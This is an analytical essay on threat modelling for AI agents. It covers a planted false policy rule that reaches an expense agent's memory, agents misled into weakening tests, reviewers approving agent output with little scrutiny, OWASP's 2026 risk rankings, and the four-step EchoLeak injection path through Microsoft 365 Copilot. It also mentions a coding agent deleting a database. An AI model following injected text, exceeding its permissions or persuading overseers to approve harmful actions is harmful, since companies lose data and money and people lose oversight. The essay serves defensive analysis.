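Suppose the expense agent handles 10,000 claims a year and wrongly approves 2 per cent of them, at an average cost of $40. The expected loss is 200 × $40 = $8,000 a year. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone misuses the service account to take $2 million. The expected loss from this is $2,000 a year, so ranking the threats by expected loss puts the small errors first. A company that followed the ranking might leave the account without a spending cap.

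Microsoft recommends ranking threats by impact alone, which puts the service account first. The team then considers likelihood when choosing a response. Frequent failures need automated controls that can keep up, such as a receipt check on every claim. For rare but severe failures, the company may rely on people, such as someone who investigates an unusual payment and suspends the account. Every threat needs an explicit response plan, even if the team considers it unlikely. Microsoft also advises teams to decide early which actions a system must never take. For this agent, those might include changing an employee's bank details.

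The argument from scale has a weakness, because multiplying a thousand severe failures a day by the loss from each still gives an enormous total. The result is too low when a team uses the chance of failure per interaction and forgets the number of interactions. Scale also matters little for this agent. At 10,000 claims a year, a one-in-a-million failure would happen by accident about once a century.

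Microsoft's approach is easier to justify when the company could not survive the loss, or when its estimate of likelihood is a guess. Nobody has good figures for how often an attacker will try to mislead a particular company's expense agent. But impact alone can't rank two threats that could each cost $2 million, and a company that can afford only one fix this month would reasonably start with the more likely one.

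The ranking also depends on what the team counts as impact. One wrong approval costs $950 and would rank low. The saved rule that caused it could cost $19,000 or more before anyone notices, so the team should assess the whole chain.

### Following an attack across zones

Schneider, who reviews the security architecture of agent systems, argues that checking components individually misses attacks with several steps. The criticism is mainly of STRIDE applied to one component at a time, but a MAESTRO analysis that stops after the seventh layer would have the same weakness.

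Schneider's alternative begins with a concrete scenario and follows it through five zones: input, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. TROOPERS's *Every Component Passed Review*, slides from a 2026 security talk, adds a trust level for each zone. For example, it labels memory "uncertain" because text from past sessions and users later returns as context.

A claimant might attach a document containing a false statement about receipts to an expense claim. The statement enters through the input zone, and the model accepts it as policy in the planning zone. The program saves that conclusion in memory. Weeks later, another claim arrives without a receipt, the search returns the false rule, and the approval tool pays the claim. Each component would pass its own review, because the claimant had permission to upload the document, no intruder entered the database, and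 the tool used the correct account.

The team then draws an attack tree, which shows the combinations of events that lead to the harm. Here the harm is payment of a claim that policy forbids:

- **Branch A:** a false rule enters memory **and** the search returns it **and** the approval tool accepts a claim without a receipt.
- **Branch B:** someone obtains the service account's credentials **and** the finance system accepts the payment.

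Either branch is enough for the attack to succeed. A receipt check in the approval tool blocks branch A, whatever happens in the model, but has no effect on branch B. Both branches end in the finance system, so a spending cap there limits the loss from either. A list of threats by layer could include all these facts without showing that both branches end in the same place.

The criticism of layer checklists is less fair to MAESTRO as the playbook describes it than to a team that only considers each of the seven layers separately. Every MAESTRO analysis must include threats that cross layers, and the playbook supplies seven patterns to look for. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies a narrower gap in the guide, which treats invented information as an isolated event and does not model how it spreads between agents. The expense example follows invented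 information through one agent's memory and tools, but not into a second agent that might rely on the first one's decisions.

Scenarios can miss threats too. Schneider's zones start from where malicious data enters, so a team that worked only from those entry points would not find the rule that the model made up, which involves no malicious data. Schneider's method ends with a check of MAESTRO's seven layers and of four properties of agents, including nondeterminism, which gives the team another chance to notice it. The two approaches therefore work better together, because scenarios show how separate weaknesses combine, and checking the layers leads the team to examine parts that no scenario covered.

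Both analyses go out of date as the system changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool called TITO, which classifies threats as part of the automated process that builds and releases software. That helps when developers add a payment tool or rewrite the approval step. It may not help when the expense policy changes but the code doesn't. If the finance department bans alcohol from expense claims and nobody updates the vector database, the agent goes on approving wine under the old policy.

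## A proposal for recording what a team does not understand

In October 2026, Dykstra proposed that teams keep records of security-relevant matters they only partly understand. He argues that attackers can exploit the gap between what an agent system does and what the people responsible for it understand, which he calls the epistemic attack surface. The company might have stopped paying for wine sooner if it had kept such a record, showing which version of the policy the agent used and who had to act when the policy changed.

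Attackers have always looked for the parts of a system that its defenders had not examined. Dykstra thinks agents change that examination because they can take part in it. Code review, testing and incident investigation all assume that people are studying passive software, but an agent may write the code, write its tests, explain both and approve the result.

### A patch from a coding agent

In Dykstra's main example, a developer asks a coding agent to investigate a reported flaw. The agent finds the vulnerability, writes a patch, updates the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the product. A human reviewer must approve it. Dykstra doesn't specify the flaw, so suppose it is in a customer portal where any signed-in user can open other customers' invoices. The agent adds a check that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it and writes two tests, which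 both pass.

Dykstra bases his claim on four shifts, which he calls pace, authorship, opacity and delegation. Pace matters because an agent can write a patch in minutes, while the reviewer reads no faster than before. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software developers, found that agents produced changes faster and in larger units than reviewers could meaningfully inspect. Teams put off understanding the code because it worked.

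Authorship is now spread across the developer who requested the patch, the model that wrote it, the program that tested it and the reviewer. If the check fails a year later, perhaps nobody will be able to explain why it was written that way. CRA's *Beyond Code* (2026), a report from an association of computing researchers, warns that the reasons for design choices are lost as developers move away from writing code.

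An experiment with 35 participants gives this some support. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had people write one short program themselves and produce another by prompting a model, then planted errors in both. On average, participants finished searching the code they had written 20 per cent faster and found 11 per cent more of the errors in it. Each task involved a single method, so the difference could be bigger or smaller in a large system.

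An agent's opacity becomes a risk when a busy reviewer accepts its fluent description of a patch as evidence that the patch is correct. The risk is greater if the agent can merge code as well as summarise it, because a mistake can then change what customers see.

### Four targets

Dykstra sorts attacks by what they exploit: intent, evidence, delegated authority or human comprehension.

An attack on intent exploits ambiguity in an instruction. For example, "Fix the invoice flaw" doesn't specify how far the agent should look. Someone who can influence the bug report or the documents the agent reads may steer it towards a narrow fix. Prompt injection is one way to do this, but an attacker can also exploit an ambiguous policy.

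An attack on evidence exploits a test that covers less than people think. For example, both of the portal's new tests might open invoices on the web page, while the download button runs different code that neither test covers. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a passed test can be. It gave 11 patching agents 213 tasks and first checked only whether the original crashing input still crashed the program. The three best agents passed more than 97 per cent of these checks, but they solved only about half the tasks when the researchers added related crashing inputs and tested whether the program still worked properly. The benchmark deliberately uses flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash, so agents may do better on ordinary ones.

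Attacks on delegated authority use permissions the agent already has. For example, an attacker can mislead an agent that is allowed to edit tests into weakening the test that would have exposed a bad patch. Each step is permitted, even though nobody in the company wanted the result.

The remaining target is the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic also had a research firm replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic used the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects.

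Someone reviewing a whole patch has more information than someone judging a single command. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of AI-written patches and explain their choices. The students cited security most often, while the professionals cited it in 27 per cent of their answers and ease of understanding in 43 per cent. The researchers suggest that the professionals may have assumed the patches were correct because they knew the patches had passed tests. If so, they were relying on the kind of evidence that Shen and colleagues found inadequate, though 14 people are too few to settle the matter.

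However, some evidence suggests that reviewers do not approve everything without scrutiny. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, found that reviewers took longer over security-related requests and asked for changes more often. The risk of careless approval is greatest where requests are frequent and look routine.

### Six conditions and a sample entry

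Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand such a system. He calls a partial understanding accountable if it meets six conditions, and he proposes a register of residual unknowns to record what lies outside the evidence. He gives no template for an entry, so the one below is invented. It draws on his proposal and on the "Evidence Validity Register" for AI systems in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which records an owner, a review date and the changes that would make evidence unreliable.

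| Condition | Field | Entry for the invoice patch |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | Claim | On the portal's web page, customers can open only their own invoices |
| | Assumptions | The login library reports the right customer number, and every request from the web page passes through the new check |
| Inspectable evidence | Evidence | The code change, the agent's two tests and 140 older tests that the agent cannot edit |
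| Assigned responsibility | Owner | The head of the portal team, who approved the patch |
| Visible residual unknowns | Still unknown | Whether invoice downloads and the mobile app use the same check |
| Actionability | Response | Downloads and mobile access stay off until a tester has tried them, and the owner can switch off the invoice page |
| Temporal maintenance | Invalidated by | A new version of the login library, a new route to invoices or a change to the tests; review after three months in any case |

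The claim is narrower than "the patch fixes the invoice flaw", which the team might have written in the pull request. The narrower wording exposes the question about downloads, and the entry includes a decision about it. Without that decision, the entry would only record what the company does not know. The owner does not have to understand the whole portal, but must be able to explain why the evidence was good enough and what would change that judgement.

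Dykstra also wants the acceptance of some unknowns to expire. In an emergency, the company might reasonably leave downloads on for a day without testing them, but that decision should not become permanent just because nobody revisited it.

### Five design principles

A register is of little use if the agent can merge the patch before anyone reads the entry, so Dykstra adds five principles for designing the system around it.

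Under *bounded delegation*, people decide in advance what the agent may do, on what evidence and with what review. The coding agent may write patches and propose tests, but someone independent must review security-sensitive changes before they are merged. Dykstra also wants the agent's authority to shrink when the evidence weakens or an assumption becomes doubtful, so a fixed list of permissions would not be enough.

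*Decoupled evidence* keeps the agent from assessing its own work. The 140 older tests count for more than the two the agent wrote, because the agent neither wrote the older tests nor can change them. The agent also should not control the approval rules, the logs or the register. A second model can help by trying to disprove the claim, but Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools and data are not truly independent.

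*Assumption tracking* attaches each assumption to the claim that depends on it, so that a change in either leads to a review of the other. *Role-specific views* show each person the part of the record they need. The reviewer needs the code change and the test results. An operator dealing with a complaint at night needs to know how to switch off the invoice page, while an executive needs to know that nobody has yet checked the mobile app.

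*Intervention-preserving design* requires that people be able to stop or reverse an action while doing so still makes a difference. The company could release the patch to a few customers first and keep the old version ready. Dykstra says that a person with only an "approve" button and a generated summary becomes a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame without being able to judge the action. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, likewise argues that users can oversee agents only if builders deliberately give them the means.

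### What should happen after an update

Dykstra proposes two tests of whether the arrangement works. The first is *evidence linkage*, which means that someone can trace each claim behind an action to inspectable evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. An auditor could try this with 20 recent patches. If the claims behind five of them can't be traced, the company has approved a quarter of the sample on grounds it can't reconstruct.

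*Invalidation latency* is the time between a change and the moment the system recognises that an earlier understanding no longer holds. Suppose an automated program installs a new version of the login library at 9:00 on Monday. The following should happen:

1. The register's software looks up every entry that depends on the library and finds the invoice patch.
2. It marks the claim as unconfirmed and alerts the head of the portal team.
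3. The agent temporarily loses permission to change the invoice code.
4. A developer checks that the new version still reports customer numbers in the same way and reruns the tests with it.
5. The owner records the result, then restores the permission or withdraws the claim.

If the alert arrives at 9:05, the latency is five minutes. If a developer happens to notice the update on Thursday at 9:00, the latency is 72 hours, during which the company relied on a claim that nobody had rechecked. Auditors can measure the latency by introducing harmless changes, such as a dependency update, an altered prompt or a missing log.

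Rerunning tests automatically after every update would not be enough, because the agent's two tests might use a simple stand-in for the login library and so pass whatever the new version did. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the general problem "evidence decay". A claim made at release can become outdated without the system failing a release test, for example because a tool's behaviour changes while its interface looks the same.

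Replacing the agent's model affects different entries. It doesn't alter the invoice patch, which is already written. But suppose the company also lets the agent correct spelling on help pages without review, because it changed nothing else in 60 trial runs. Those runs tested only the old model. Even for that model the evidence was limited, since by Srivastava's calculation 60 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

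Srivastava grades the response so that the team does not have to start over after every update. If evidence depends critically on the model, a very small change calls for a human review, a minor update calls for a new test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. If the model is only relevant, each response is one step milder. After a major model change, the spelling agent would go back to proposing corrections for approval until it had passed a new trial, while the invoice entry would stay as it was.

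The scheme depends on complete lists of dependencies. If nobody had listed the login library, the invoice entry would have looked unaffected. Srivastava requires a new test after any larger change when an entry lists no dependencies, but that rule does not cover an entry with an incomplete list. His rules also do not account for many small updates adding up to a large change.

### Delegation to people and accepted risk

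Dykstra answers the objection that companies already delegate to unpredictable people by pointing to differences between people and agents in responsibility, pace, candour and resistance to manipulation. He adds that institutions took centuries to build the arrangements that support such delegation, including contracts, professional licences and liability. He does not claim that people are safe delegates, since insiders also betray their employers and groups let responsibility lapse. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies likewise say in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

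The reply is strongest on responsibility, because a more capable model would still not be answerable for its work. The differences in pace and candour could narrow, since a company can limit how many patches an agent proposes each day and developers may produce models that signal doubt more reliably. The contrast is also weaker for suppliers than for colleagues, because a customer can rarely question the programmers behind closed software, although it may have a contract to enforce.

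Ordinary risk acceptance also deals with incomplete knowledge. An executive might sign a line in a risk register that rates AI-written code as a medium risk. Dykstra objects that the signature doesn't show what the executive knew. From the invoice entry, she would learn that the mobile app is untested, who is dealing with it and what would reopen the decision. She may still accept the risk, and recording it doesn't remove it or transfer it to anyone else.

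Dykstra's closest precedent is the assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system has a property such as safety. Traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and a change process that people manage, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "living safety case" that teams update when the model, data or tools change. Dykstra's main addition is to ask how an attacker might exploit the argument, especially when the agent has produced some of the evidence.

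### Costs and open questions

Dykstra's proposal is conceptual, and he reports no field trial. Nobody has shown that teams with such a register suffer fewer incidents or notice them sooner. Srivastava's scheme is more detailed, but he demonstrates it on an invented refund agent and states that no part of it has been empirically validated. The experiments on patches and reviewers support the account of the problem but do not test either proposed solution.

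Dykstra lists measurement as an open question. He suggests counting the share of critical assumptions that a team has recorded, or checking whether the team can reconstruct and reverse an action. The first measure is difficult because a team can't calculate the share without knowing about the assumptions it missed. Linking claims to evidence also has a limit, since a claim may be perfectly traceable to a test that proves very little.

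A register also cannot list what nobody has thought of, though Dykstra says it can turn some unknown unknowns into known unknowns. For example, the expense agent's team might never imagine that the model would invent a receipt rule and save it. The team could still write "nobody has checked what the model's notes contain", which would give someone a reason to look. The register would not help if the team didn't realise that the program saved notes at all.

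Keeping the register up to date may be the largest practical obstacle. If agents produce 40 patches a day and each entry takes ten minutes, the entries take someone six hours and 40 minutes a day, not counting rechecks after updates. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) warns that faster code generation will only move the bottleneck downstream unless each change automatically shows which claims and tests it affects. Dykstra concedes that how to detect these effects remains largely unspecified.

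Teams can reduce the work by being selective. Dykstra asks only for critical assumptions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) estimates how much work it would take to renew each piece of evidence. It lets software maintain low-impact claims and reserves human work for high-stakes ones. The portal team might keep full entries for login, payment and invoice code and none for spelling corrections, provided the agent's permissions confine those corrections to the help pages.

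If an agent fills in the entries to save time, it is again producing the evidence for its own work. Dykstra would let AI draft material that others can check independently, but he leaves open where the limit should be. He also leaves open who should be accountable for an action that involves a model provider, a tool vendor and the company using both. Commercial pressure and fear of liability give all three a reason to record fewer unknowns.

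The register needs protection because an attacker who could edit it might delete the question about the mobile app, and one who could only read it would learn that nobody had tested the app.

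## How OWASP ranked the three exposures in 2026

Knowing what has gone wrong in other systems helps a team decide which unknowns to examine first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks such risks in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's free guidance as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents. OWASP is, however, neither a regulator nor a standards body.

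### Votes and incidents

Earlier editions of the list were based entirely on practitioners' votes. For the edition of 3 August 2026, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories. Only 6,639 incidents had enough detail to sort, so the remaining 14 per cent were left out.

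Votes count for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter. The leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier where votes and incidents differ sharply. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Methodology and Data* describes an earlier list of web risks that OWASP also ordered partly by data and partly by surveys.

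The weights alone don't determine the order, because votes and incident counts must first be converted into comparable scores. The simplest method, a weighted average of ranks, doesn't seem to produce the published result. Prompt injection came first in the vote and outside the top ten by incidents, so its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second overall, and its vote and incident rankings agreed. If it ranked second on both, its average would be 2 and it would have taken first place. Scores that reflect the size of a lead in the vote could explain the published order, as could an adjustment by the project's leaders.

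| Exposure | 2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Supply chain fell one place only because excessive agency overtook it, so the drop isn't evidence that supply chains became safer. Unbounded consumption, which covers runaway computing costs and overload, rose from tenth to sixth. That was a bigger rise than excessive agency's, which some summaries wrongly call the biggest on the list.

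The changes also make old reference codes ambiguous. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (Ramdan, 2025), a guide updated in November 2026, reports that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries that month. A team that records a finding by its code should add the year.

### Prompt injection

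OWASP defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the input may come from an attacker or a legitimate user, so it need not be malicious. The 2026 edition includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and counts tool results, saved memories and the model's intermediate reasoning as possible routes for injection.

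OWASP's definition of prompt injection has widened since 2023, when it closely linked the term to jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking its safety rules. By 2025, SC Media reports, OWASP distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection.

Like David C, OWASP attributes prompt injection to the lack of any enforced boundary within the context window. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, a flaw that careful developers could largely avoid, but he now regards prompt injection as unavoidable.

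As the main mitigation, OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Filters are still worth having, but the security-testing firm Citadelo gives them lower priority in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

### Excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever triggered that output, such as a hallucination, a prompt injection or another agent that has been compromised. OWASP identifies three root causes of excessive agency.

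| Excess | OWASP's example | Main mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | An agent needs to read documents, but its extension can also change and delete them | Provide only the tools and functions that the task needs |
| Permissions | A tool that only reads a database signs in with an account that can also add, change and delete records | Restrict the account in the database itself, and act with the user's own access rights |
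| Autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | Have a person approve high-impact actions |

Removing one kind of excess can leave the others in place. The employee wants the email assistant to answer routine messages, so its send function isn't excessive. The assistant would still have excessive permissions if it could send mail from a colleague's account, and excessive autonomy if it could send a contract without asking the employee.

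OWASP also wants the system that receives a request, which for the assistant would be the mail server, to check whether the action is allowed, so that the model never makes that decision. Logs and limits on the number of actions give the company a chance to notice a problem before the damage grows, but they don't prevent excessive agency.

### Supply chain

OWASP's supply-chain entry covers weaknesses that can affect the integrity of training data, models and the platforms that run them. These weaknesses arise partly because developers now download adapters, small files that change how a model behaves, and use outside services to merge models or convert them to other formats. An attacker can tamper with a model at these points without touching the company's code. The 2026 edition adds cases in which a model that a team has approved does not match its description.

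A model's documentation can state where the model came from but can't prove it. OWASP therefore recommends signing files, checking hashes and verifying the publisher, as SC Media explains. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If it matches the publisher's, the file has not changed since the publisher computed it, though the publisher may have included something harmful from the start. Ramdan also recommends keeping an inventory of components and using a fixed version of each.

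An agent's tools can fall under two entries. The 2023 list had a separate category for insecure plugins, which OWASP later dropped. Excessive agency now covers what a tool is allowed to do, and supply chain covers where it came from. For example, a mail-sending MCP server from an unknown publisher falls under both.

### Why few prompt injections appear in the data

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean examples reach a public database. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Invicti, which sells application security, interprets the low count as a measure of spending on defence and a sign that the defences work.

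The count can't establish that by itself. If attackers make 10,000 attempts and defences stop 99.9 per cent of them, ten succeed. Ten also succeed if attackers make ten attempts and nobody stops any. The database looks the same in both cases, although the danger to an undefended company is very different. And if a high count is taken as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of good defence, no count could ever move prompt injection down the list.

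The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If he is right, defences inside the model probably don't explain the low count. Limits on what an agent can do might explain it, since an injection that fools an agent with no dangerous tools may do no harm worth recording. But the rise of excessive agency suggests that many companies have not set such limits.

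Under-reporting is another possibility. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many customers use. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has an entry, but an attack on one company's in-house assistant probably wouldn't get one. The company may not realise that a message influenced its agent, and it has little reason to publicise the attack if it does.

Some prompt injections may also appear in the data under another label. If a stranger's message makes the email assistant forward client files, prompt injection is the cause, sensitive information disclosure is the result, and excessive agency helps explain why the damage was possible. A classifier that assigns only one label may well label the incident by its result, because incident reports usually describe what was lost in more detail than how the agent went wrong. OWASP reviewed eight incidents from early 2026 and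 used several labels. Claw Times reports that OWASP placed a breach of Mexican government agencies under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse.

Alternatively, prompt injection may be less dangerous in practice than practitioners fear. It is easy to demonstrate and has led the list since 2023, which could influence how people vote. Criminals may find stolen passwords easier to use. Some of the people who promote the list also sell protection. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. That is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the vote was wrong.

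| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many attempts but few successes, with more successes against weakly defended systems | Records of blocked and successful attempts, along with the defences in use |
| Under-reporting | Many more cases in private records than in public ones | Confidential surveys and the files of insurers and incident investigators |
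| Misclassification | Many incidents under other labels that began with injected text | A sample relabelled by hand, with separate labels for cause and result |
| Lower risk than feared | Few attempts and little harm even where defences are weak | Long-term monitoring of weakly defended systems |

Several of these explanations could be partly true. Misclassification would be the easiest to test, because OWASP has already collected the incidents. Under-reporting is harder to test, and a new European law will help only a little. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report an actively exploited vulnerability. As Constantin notes, the law governs products, not how companies deploy agents, so attacks on many in-house assistants would remain unreported.

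Before OWASP had an AI list, Miessler, one of its project leaders, objected that the data security vendors contributed to its Top 10 lists reflected each vendor's business and training. The 2026 AI list avoids that bias by drawing on public databases, but these depend on what people choose to report. Prompt injection's first place is therefore best read as expert judgement that the incident data neither confirms nor refutes.

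### Excessive agency and misinformation

Practitioners' votes and incident data are consistent on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026) that the match is clearest here. Citadelo reports that OWASP has the highest confidence in sensitive information disclosure, but by either account the evidence is stronger for excessive agency than for prompt injection. The two sources are not fully independent, since practitioners hear about incidents before they vote.

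Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another vendor, links the rise to a change in what companies deploy. London told ReversingLabs that most applications in 2024 were chat interfaces or tools that performed one step, but that agents with memory, file access and several tools had become normal by 2026.

Larry Maccherone of the software firm Lumenize disputes the ranking, arguing that a system needs enough agency to repair its own security flaws and that cutting its powers may leave it less secure. The objection has some force against blanket restrictions but less against OWASP's definition, because what counts as excessive depends on the task. An agent that repairs code needs permission to edit code but not access to payroll.

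The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which OWASP defines as false, incomplete or unsupported output credible enough to influence a person, a program or an agent. Voters ranked it near the bottom, while incidents alone would have put it near the top. The gap for prompt injection ran in the opposite direction. Misinformation finished seventh, up from ninth.

An agent may act on a wrong answer. Invicti suggests that many teams still picture a chatbot giving that answer to someone who can ignore it. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a serious vulnerability and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. The expense agent's invented receipt rule costs more, because the agent keeps making payments under it.

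OWASP recommends separating the step that generates a claim from the step that acts on it, with a check in between, such as the expense agent's receipt check.

The incident count may exaggerate misinformation, though. People who receive a false answer can often see that it is wrong and report it, but they may not notice hidden instructions in an email. A database of AI harms is also likely to contain many false answers, so the mix of databases affects the ranking. OWASP also lists invented facts among the triggers of excessive agency, so an agent that deletes a record because of an invented fact could count under either heading.

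### The separate list for agents

OWASP developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 experts and published it on 9 December 2025. The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers systems in which the model can use tools, keep memories and affect other systems. A program that summarises pasted text needs only the LLM list, but the email assistant needs both.

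The agentic list spreads the three exposures over several entries. The match below is approximate, and the examples are those that OWASP gives.

| Exposure | Entries in the agentic list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak |
| | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| Excessive agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
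| | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials that let agents exceed their intended scope |
| | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | A flaw in AutoGPT, an early agent |
| Supply-chain compromise | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An exploit involving GitHub's MCP server |

The finer division helps an analyst follow an attack through a system and see that each step needs a different control. When a stranger's message changes what the email assistant is trying to do, ASI01 applies. If the assistant saves the false instruction, ASI06 also applies. ASI02 covers the message it then sends with a legitimate tool.

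Four entries don't fit neatly into the table. ASI07 concerns insecure messages between agents, and ASI08 concerns failures that spread from one automated system to another. ASI09 covers agents whose confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions, which weakens the human check that OWASP recommends as a safeguard against excessive autonomy. ASI10 covers rogue agents. Its example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a database, although that incident also fits excessive agency.

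The lists name risks and suggest mitigations but don't enforce anything while an agent runs. OWASP's September announcement also introduced the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help with that enforcement.

### How mature the evidence is

A category can appear in a well-known list before anyone has tested it properly on a working agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) examined this gap by reviewing 66 studies published since 2022 and 11 benchmarks and test environments. It looked more closely at 22 studies that attacked agents and released code, data or other material for inspection.

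Those 22 studies mostly test attacks on a single agent through its prompts and reasoning, memory and tools. The researchers found less on long-lasting attacks, interactions between agents and people, and complex groups of agents. They also list supply-chain risks among the subjects that need more work. Prompt injection therefore has some of the strongest laboratory evidence of the three exposures, despite its low incident count. That evidence shows that such attacks can succeed, but not how often anyone attempts them against real companies.

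Baek and colleagues' method of describing attacks would also help with the labelling problem in OWASP's data. They record separately which part of the system an attack affects, which trust boundary it crosses, which security property it violates and what kind of agent the researchers tested. With this method, the forwarded client files would have one label for the incoming message and another for the loss of confidentiality, so nobody would have to choose between them.

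Ten of the 11 benchmarks come from studies among the 22, so the two sets are not independent evidence. Released code lets others inspect an experiment but doesn't mean anyone has repeated it. The researchers limit their conclusions to the studies they selected, because the smaller group would exclude good work without public material.

Even within that group, studies measure success differently, which makes their attack rates hard to compare. Some do not preserve enough of an agent's state for others to reconstruct what happened. Few test a defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts, so the laboratory evidence can't yet show whether defences work well enough to explain the low number of prompt injections in OWASP's data.

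## EchoLeak: prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Researchers discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack. EchoLeak shows that prompt injection can work against a widely used product, but it provides little evidence of how often criminals try it.

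### Discovery, repair and severity

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents, dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Aim Labs and Microsoft published their accounts on 11 June.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, Microsoft published the entry only for transparency. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a page of answers for customers, reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence of exploitation.

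Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is high. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows how each arrived at its score. Both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. They disagreed on two points:

| Factor | Microsoft | NVD | NVD's score with only this factor changed |
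|---|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw reach resources that a different security authority protects? | Yes | No | 8.6 |
| Could an attacker alter data? | To a small extent | No | 8.2 |

The last column shows the result of the standard scoring formula. The bigger disagreement is over whether the attack crossed a trust boundary, which is also the main design question in this case. Aim Labs describes the result as a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but neither score supports that description, because the main danger was disclosure.

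### From an outsider's email to a channel out

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' full account. At the level of system design, the data took four steps:

1. An outsider emails an employee. The message enters through the company's mail server like any other. This is ordinary code at a trust boundary that the company already knows about.
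2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. The program searches her mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and copies passages that seem relevant into the context window. The outsider's message can be among them. **The missing trust boundary is here**, between the outsider's text and the company's data.
3. The model writes an answer based on everything in the context window, so the outsider's text can influence which private details the answer contains. This is an unpredictable region.
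4. The employee's program displays the answer. Displaying it could trigger a request to a server outside the company, and that request could carry private details. This is ordinary code at another trust boundary.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link. The attack still works only if the victim uses Copilot and its search retrieves the outsider's message. Anything in the context window could then leak, including the earlier conversation and the files Copilot had fetched.

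EchoLeak is another example of the confused deputy, in which two conventional controls worked as designed but didn't stop the attack. The first allowed only employees to put questions to Copilot, but the outsider didn't need to ask any. The second limited Copilot to what the employee was allowed to read, which included everything the outsider wanted.

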